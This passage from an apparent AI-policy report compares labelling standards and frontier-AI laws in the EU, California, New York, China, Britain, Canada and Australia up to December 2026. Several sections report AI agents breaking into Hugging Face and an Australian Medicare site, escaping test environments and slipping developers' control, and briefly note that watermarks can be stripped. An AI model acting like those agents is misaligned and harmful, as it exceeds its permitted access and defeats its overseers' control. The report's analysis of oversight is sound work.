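The C2PA standard has changed some products. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images from its DALL-E 3 model in February 2024, seven months after it promised the White House that it would develop ways of marking AI content. The standard gave companies a ready-made way to keep that promise, although the promise did not require them to use C2PA.

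Labelling is less common across the whole market than among the White House signatories, which scored highly for it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. Even fewer put a visible label on realistic fakes. The signatories that made such tools were mostly large companies with a reputation to protect, whereas the 50 generators included many smaller services. The comparison suggests that a voluntary standard spreads much faster among the companies that helped to write it than among others.

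The study was published before the AI Act required generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. That duty has applied to new generators since 2 August 2026, and those already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Repeating the study in 2027 could help separate the effect of the legal duty from that of the voluntary standard.

An image label also depends on the platform that displays the image. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA records, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. None of the eight preserved the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The publication Indicator tested more than 500 AI-generated posts on several large platforms that year and found that only about 30% were correctly labeled. Some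 of the same companies had helped to develop C2PA or promised to use it.

Do Not Track had a similar problem with websites that ignored its signal. A platform may gain little from reading a C2PA record, because a label could make users less interested in a popular post.

Neither method stops someone who is determined to deceive. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed watermarks by adding noise to an image and having an AI model reconstruct it, with little visible damage. Switching off the watermark is even easier for people who run an open model on their own computers. In the original code for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, they could do it by deleting a single line.

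## Where did voluntary steps become law, and what did the law keep?

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have based legal duties on the safety frameworks that companies began publishing in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. Under all nine, a developer is expected to write a framework, disclose it, assess its models' risks and reduce them. The strictest US state bills failed, and the ones that became law stayed close to what companies were already doing.

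### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. The Act left most of the detail on how to do this to a code of practice. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, was supposed to have the code ready by 2 May 2025.

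Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025), the final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of models with systemic risk.

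The first draft, in November, named six risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final text, in July, dropped automated AI research and discrimination as separate categories. Companies must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of these they pursue. The experts also removed a duty to check the copyright status of data sets obtained from other firms.

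Procedures became more exact. The first draft described outside testing in general terms, while the final version requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The final version also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Company lobbying during the drafting doesn't seem to have weakened the text on these points.

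The safety chapter follows the same if-then structure as the companies' own frameworks. If a signatory judges a model's risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This is the closest thing to a pause commitment in the Western rules discussed here, although each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. A later European Commission list has 21 companies, including Anthropic, and shows that xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", and no Chinese company was among the early signatories.

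Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). His objection about scope has some merit, since the Act doesn't mention risk committees or require outside evaluators. But the code binds only those who sign it. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

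Mistral could sign the code without publishing the framework it had promised at Seoul. Signatories with a model in the systemic-risk category must give their framework to the AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and were not affected by the later postponement of the rules on high-risk systems. The AI Office could not impose penalties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

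### California's two bills

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond company practice. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have put duties on firms that rent out computing power. According to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*, the attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take "reasonable care" threatened public safety, so a court could have judged whether the company's precautions were good enough.

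Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed in his veto message that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, but objected that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and its capabilities (quoted in a committee analysis, California State Assembly, 2025).

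Newsom then asked three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead an expert working group. Its June 2025 report drew on the history of industries such as tobacco, where companies had hidden what they knew about their products' dangers from the public. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that governments collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent testing.

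State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to put these recommendations into law. In July 2025 he added compulsory outside audits starting in 2030. A later analysis by the California State Assembly says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, raised the annual revenue at which the heaviest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust some of the law's terms by regulation. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

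The working group therefore got most of what it wanted on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, but much less on independent testing, where developers only have to say whether outsiders took part.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those above the revenue threshold must publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its most unusual feature is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

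Companies could once break these promises without legal penalty. The promises are now enforceable, but companies still write them, so a company that promises little runs less risk of breaking the law than one that promises a lot. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish and explain any important change within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for providing "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risks call for verified compliance.

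Anthropic endorsed the bill and offers the best argument for turning existing practice into law. It said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that doing so would keep developers from quietly abandoning those practices as models became more capable or competition grew. However, the law doesn't stop a company from abandoning a practice openly.

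### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required outside audits and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta opposed the bill through industry groups it belonged to.

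Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's law. They also removed the audits and the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The law now applies from 1 January 2027.

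New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules under the Act and enforce them. Officials could therefore make the duties stricter without new legislation, a power California had given up. Large developers must also file information about their ownership with the state.

### What each set of rules requires

The table compares a typical company framework with the three sets of rules. The state columns draw mainly on CSIS and on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill. The EU column shows the code's commitments for signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

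| | Typical company framework | EU: AI Act and code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes, by choice | Must go to the AI Office; public summary only in some cases | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it | Promised, but the company can change it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Seldom a firm commitment | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | To the state within 72 hours |
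| Protect whistleblowers | Some companies offer an internal channel | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel at large developers | Not in the Act |
| Accept outside audit | Some companies use outside testers | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | No, but must disclose any outside testing | No, but must disclose any outside testing |
| Pause at a threshold | Some promises, which the leading companies have weakened | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | No | No |
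| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not the code, but its fines can be much larger than California's. A company with €10 billion in yearly sales could owe up to €300 million in the EU, whereas California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum.

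Neither state law requires a company to stop at a threshold. A company's promise to pause could still become enforceable if it appeared in the framework the company publishes under the law, so its lawyers have a good reason to advise leaving it out. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

Audit requirements are less settled. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which resembles the other two state laws but requires audits by independent outsiders. In June the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Congress may still override all these state rules.

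### China regulated before it had standards

China's government regulated generative AI without waiting for companies to develop their own practice. It published draft rules on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final Interim Measures in July, and they took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

The consultation seems to have softened the final rules. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final text required them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. Regulators also exempted companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, China's internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

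The technical detail came later, in February 2024, when the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a document explaining how to carry out the assessment. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must draw at least 1,000 of them at random for each test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The committee's work became a national standard in 2025, two years after the rules it supports. In the meantime, Chinese providers, unlike European makers of high-risk systems, had to comply, and they worked out the requirements with regulators as they registered.

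China issued its labelling rule and the accompanying standard almost together. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to visibly label AI-generated content that could mislead people and embed a hidden mark in the file's data. A mandatory national standard, which took effect the same day, specifies both. Platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users when they find one. This duty to check addresses the problem C2PA has had with Western platforms.

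China regulated AI quickly, without a long voluntary phase, but its rules deal mostly with content, including politically sensitive content. They don't require companies to publish a framework for severe risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. For those risks, China has also relied on voluntary safety commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

### New documents for new laws

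Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment from the voluntary policy.

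OpenAI published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, more than four months after SB 53 took effect and less than three months before EU enforcement began. Until May, outsiders judging the company's compliance with California law had to rely on its older Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers the four risks named in the EU code, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it with EU as well as California requirements in mind.

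Both companies now have one document for regulators and another for their own policy. They can set themselves higher standards in the policy document without risking a fine, but employees and outsiders may find it hard to tell which promises are binding.

### The alleged breaches of SB 53

The first accusation came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" hacking ability. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of that ability and was being cautious. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a highly capable model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them.

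OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

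If a company can decide what its framework means in the same report that announces a release, a duty to follow the framework restrains it very little. A court might take a stricter view, but none has ruled yet.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, this time involving the new document. In that document, OpenAI had said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

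OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them without publishing them, but SB 53 requires large developers to include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report on each new model. The accusation therefore looks stronger than the one in February, when the two sides disagreed about what a sentence meant.

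### An attack that the law did not cover

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the attack was a serious break-in but hurt nobody physically. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

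SB 1047 might have helped, since its duty of reasonable care did not depend on what a company had promised. But it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not realise at the time what its agents were doing.

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have halted development under its own rules. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" one that met the framework's Critical threshold for hacking, though OpenAI had not rated it Critical. SB 53 can punish a company for ignoring a threshold in its framework, but the company is usually the first to judge whether a model has reached it.

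In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted legislators to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its first page: the state's general unfair competition law and public nuisance, an old doctrine used against activities that endanger a community. SB 53 is not among the grounds named there.

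According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They also accuse the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and heavily edited messages (also reported in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

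An OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's choice of grounds suggests that SB 53 was a poor fit for the case, though he might still use it. California's older unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could become part of the argument. The older law also covers statements that a company makes outside its framework. A state could have brought much the same case over misleading safety promises without SB 53.

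The AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had already prepared their documents and had either signed the code or found another way to comply. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

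TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology site, says that one group of questions in the requests, on copyright and transparency, was aimed especially at companies that had stayed away from voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. The Act had required that summary for new models since August 2025. If the account is right, some providers ignored a legal duty for a year while there was no penalty for doing so.

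The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. It had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In September a Commission spokesman had said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the EU could recall a model in an extreme case (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

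*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. But the code calls on signatories to manage risks throughout development. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any general-purpose model.

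### What can a comparison show so early?

A researcher comparing conduct before and after these laws would have eleven months of data from California and four months of EU enforcement. New York's law has not taken effect. Companies also began preparing before the laws took effect, so the "before" period would include some of the laws' effects. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, dates from December 2025.

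Any effect of the laws is harder to see because legislators mostly required what the leading companies already did. A company that had published a framework since 2023 could comply without changing how it built anything. A researcher would learn more from the duties that were new. In California, for example, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. Those summaries do not go to the public.

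The Hugging Face attack makes the law's effect even harder to isolate. OpenAI tightened its controls on training in August 2026, the month the AI Office gained its powers, but the company attributed the change to the attack and its own test results. It is also hard to find a comparable developer that these laws don't cover, because the laws of both states and the EU apply to the same few companies.

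Outsiders can already check whether a document exists, when it appeared and whether it contains what the company said it would. This is how the Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents starting in January 2027. The report will combine the incidents and leave out names, so readers won't be able to match them to a particular company's promises.

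## Why did Britain, Canada and Australia consult without passing a general AI law?

Britain, Canada and Australia began much as the EU did, with discussion papers, voluntary documents and plans for binding rules. By December 2026 none of them had passed a general AI law, meaning one that covers AI across many sectors or puts duties on the makers of the most powerful models. They do have laws against particular harms, such as Britain's ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent.

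| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main consultations | March–June 2023, more than 400 written replies | August–September 2023, on a voluntary code; October 2025, on a new strategy, more than 11,000 replies | June–August 2023, more than 500 replies; September–October 2024, about 300 |
| Binding rules planned | A bill on the most powerful models, promised in July 2024 | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, proposed in September 2024 |
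| What happened to them | Ministers never published the bill and all but dropped it in December 2025 | The bill died in January 2025 | The government dropped them in December 2025 |
| Position in December 2026 | Ministers prefer an international agreement | No replacement law | The government plans a new law and a regulator |

### Britain's missing bill

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them, so the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with lending. The regulators got no new powers, though the government expected to later require them by law to consider the principles.

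In February 2024, the government kept the principles non-statutory in its response to the consultation. It offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once governments understood the risks better, but it set no test for when that would be.

In February 2024, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would create a statutory code. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, AI companies would have had to share test data with the government, tell it when they planned a system above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight. Labour also pledged in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most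 powerful models. After Labour won the election in July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme, and it listed no AI bill for that session.

The government then delayed the bill repeatedly. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put it off to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also settle whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. A separate consultation on that question had drawn more than 11,500 replies. His successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers hoped to deal with harms from AI through the existing Online Safety Act and an amendment to a crime bill.

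Labour held 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and could have found time for a short bill on a few companies, so a shortage of parliamentary time is a poor explanation for this. The government itself made the bill harder to write by choosing to add copyright, which brought in a dispute between AI developers and the music, film and publishing industries.

American policy probably mattered more. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. That September the two countries signed a technology agreement, alongside which US companies promised to invest about £31 billion. The timing fits the Guardian's account, though it doesn't show that American officials asked Britain to drop the bill. Ministers may have acted because they expected the US government to dislike it.

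### What ministers said in 2026

Pressure for a law returned in the autumn of 2026, after reports that AI agents had broken into government systems in several countries. Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, had given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. The government refused to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could escape human control, but was still considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

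Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban on training. Copyright law also does nothing about models trained abroad and sold in Britain, as most leading companies' models are.

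Days later, in Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister said he would legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on institutions. He compared the AI Security Institute, with its hundred or more technical experts, to the factory inspectors of 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. But the inspectors had legal powers that the institute lacks, so the comparison also weakens his argument.

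MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this their main complaint in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to give it access to a model before release, report incidents or let anyone verify their safety claims, and the government has no power to halt a release. The committee recommended new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

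On 30 November Burnham chose to seek an international agreement. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would stay in control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check their work. In the meantime, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also favours using the G20 presidency, but warns that this needs the support of the United States and China.

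The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the frankest reason for not legislating when he told the BBC on 6 December that a British law might mean the country "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed requiring independent testing before release by law. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

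Reynolds combined two risks, that companies would leave Britain and that they would withdraw the institute's early access to their models. The second is more likely. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell their models in the EU, where the law is stricter than anything Britain has proposed. Britain is a smaller market, but a company would still give up a lot of revenue by leaving it over a testing rule. It would lose almost nothing by withdrawing the institute's early access. Officials would have less to lose if the law required companies to provide that access.

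The government may not be as opposed to legal powers as Reynolds sounded. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Downing Street's summary of the bill on 30 November describes tougher security rules for essential services and data centres, and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but does not mention such a power.

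### Canada's code and its lost Act

Canada started with legislation. In June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the third part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but left the government to define "high-impact" later by regulation. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

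The government had introduced the Act without a public consultation. Champagne's department said it held more than 300 meetings afterwards, and critics objected that most were with businesses. In late 2023 Champagne proposed long amendments that listed the high-impact uses, such as hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models.

He launched the voluntary code on 27 September 2023, after his department had consulted on it for only a few weeks, to cover the years before the Act could take effect. The code applies to advanced generative AI, and companies that develop a system for public use make more commitments under it than those that only manage one. Developers of public systems promise, for example, to have outsiders audit the system before release, to describe its training data and to provide a free way of detecting the images and audio it generates. Cohere, BlackBerry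 and Telus were among the first to sign, and the list later passed 40 organisations. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian company Shopify, refused to sign, saying that Canada needed more "builders" and not more "referees".

Bill C-27 stalled in a House of Commons committee, which began voting on it clause by clause in 2024 and spent its time on the privacy sections. That autumn, an unrelated dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and with it all pending government bills, including C-27.

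Lack of parliamentary time therefore explains Canada's case far better than Britain's, at least up to that point. The Liberals had no majority, and the AI section could move no faster than the contested privacy bill it was tied to. The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft criticised the Act before the committee in early 2024, but dozens of civil society groups and academics wanted the government to withdraw it too, because they thought it was too weak and badly prepared. The Act had few firm supporters outside the government. American pressure can't have stopped it directly, since it lapsed two weeks before Trump took office.

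The Liberals could have brought the Act back after they won the April 2025 election, as they did by June with a cybersecurity bill that had died on the same day. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said that month that he would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits. He also argued that Canada could do little alone while the United States and China had no interest in restrictions. Mark Carney's government was negotiating with Trump over tariffs at the time and soon gave up a tax on large technology companies to keep the talks going. A new AI law would have created another point of conflict, though Solomon's stated reasons are enough to explain his decision.

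In October 2025 Solomon held a 30-day consultation on a new national strategy. It drew far more replies than any earlier Canadian consultation on AI, but he had already stated his view on broad regulation.

### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia's government came close to a law through consultation alone. It published a discussion paper in June 2023 and received more than 500 submissions. In its interim response in January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from high-risk AI.

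On 5 September 2024, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published two documents. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard contained ten guardrails for any organisation that develops or uses AI, such as testing systems, keeping records, ensuring human control and telling people when they are dealing with AI. The other document proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. Nine were the same as in the voluntary standard. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people a system affects, and the proposal replaced it with an assessment to show that a company complied. Husic asked whether to introduce the compulsory guardrails by amending existing laws, passing a framework law that other laws could draw on, or passing a single AI Act.

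A company that adopted the standard early would have been nearly ready for the law. But Husic lost his cabinet post in the reshuffle after Labor won the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. Husic, by then a backbencher, argued for a single Act.

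Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the compulsory guardrails. The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported that the government would rely on existing laws and stress AI's economic benefits. The government also promised "targeted laws where needed", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that it set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute.

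The wish for investment and the view that existing law was enough are the better-supported explanations for the change, since both appear in the government's own plan and in the Productivity Commission's advice. Business groups had made similar arguments, but the Commission reached its view through its own inquiry, so their influence is hard to separate from the Commission's. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The threat may have made an AI Act less attractive, although it did not stop Australia from banning under-16s from social media that December. The election does not explain the change, because Labor returned with a larger majority.

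### After the Medicare breach

The December plan lasted about seven months. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards that the government would put into law, with a bill due in early 2027 (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). According to Computer Weekly, he said that Australia had until then dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, which was the approach the plan had recommended. At first the standards mainly covered data centres' energy use and payment for artists whose work AI companies train on.

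Two months later the government learned that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had taken information without permission from a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) said this happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologised for the breach and the company's response. Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

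On 10 November he announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Companies that want to offer frontier models in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development, assess serious risks, publish safety frameworks, accept outside testing and report incidents quickly. Incident reports would cover "misaligned behavior", where a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The regulator could fine companies that don't comply, and the AI Safety Institute would test the models (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

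The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by officials in the prime minister's department (PM&C). The reviewers found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and concluded that regulation should create incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed. One option they raised is a new crime of failing to prevent harm by a model.

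Much of this is still only a plan. The review recommends that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting rule but creates no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The November announcement also gave no date for introducing the legislation. In December 2026, as in September 2024, Australia therefore has detailed proposals but no bill. However, ministers can now point to a recent incident, and they have said that they will legislate instead of asking whether they should.

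The breach made it harder to argue that existing law was enough. Two months after the disclosure, it was still unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. The government had also cited investment as a reason to reject an AI Act in 2025, but in 2026 it said that the new duties would build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Neither claim came with evidence of how investors had responded to AI rules.

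### Did the code and the standard change what companies did?

No public study seems to compare signatories of Canada's code with other companies, or to check each signatory against its promises as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The code doesn't require companies to report their progress. Many signatories advise on AI or use it but don't build advanced models, so the more demanding promises barely apply to them.

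Even for a company that does build models, the code's effect would be hard to isolate. Cohere also signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so if Cohere improved its testing, a researcher could not tell which of the three promises led to the change, or whether business customers had asked for it.

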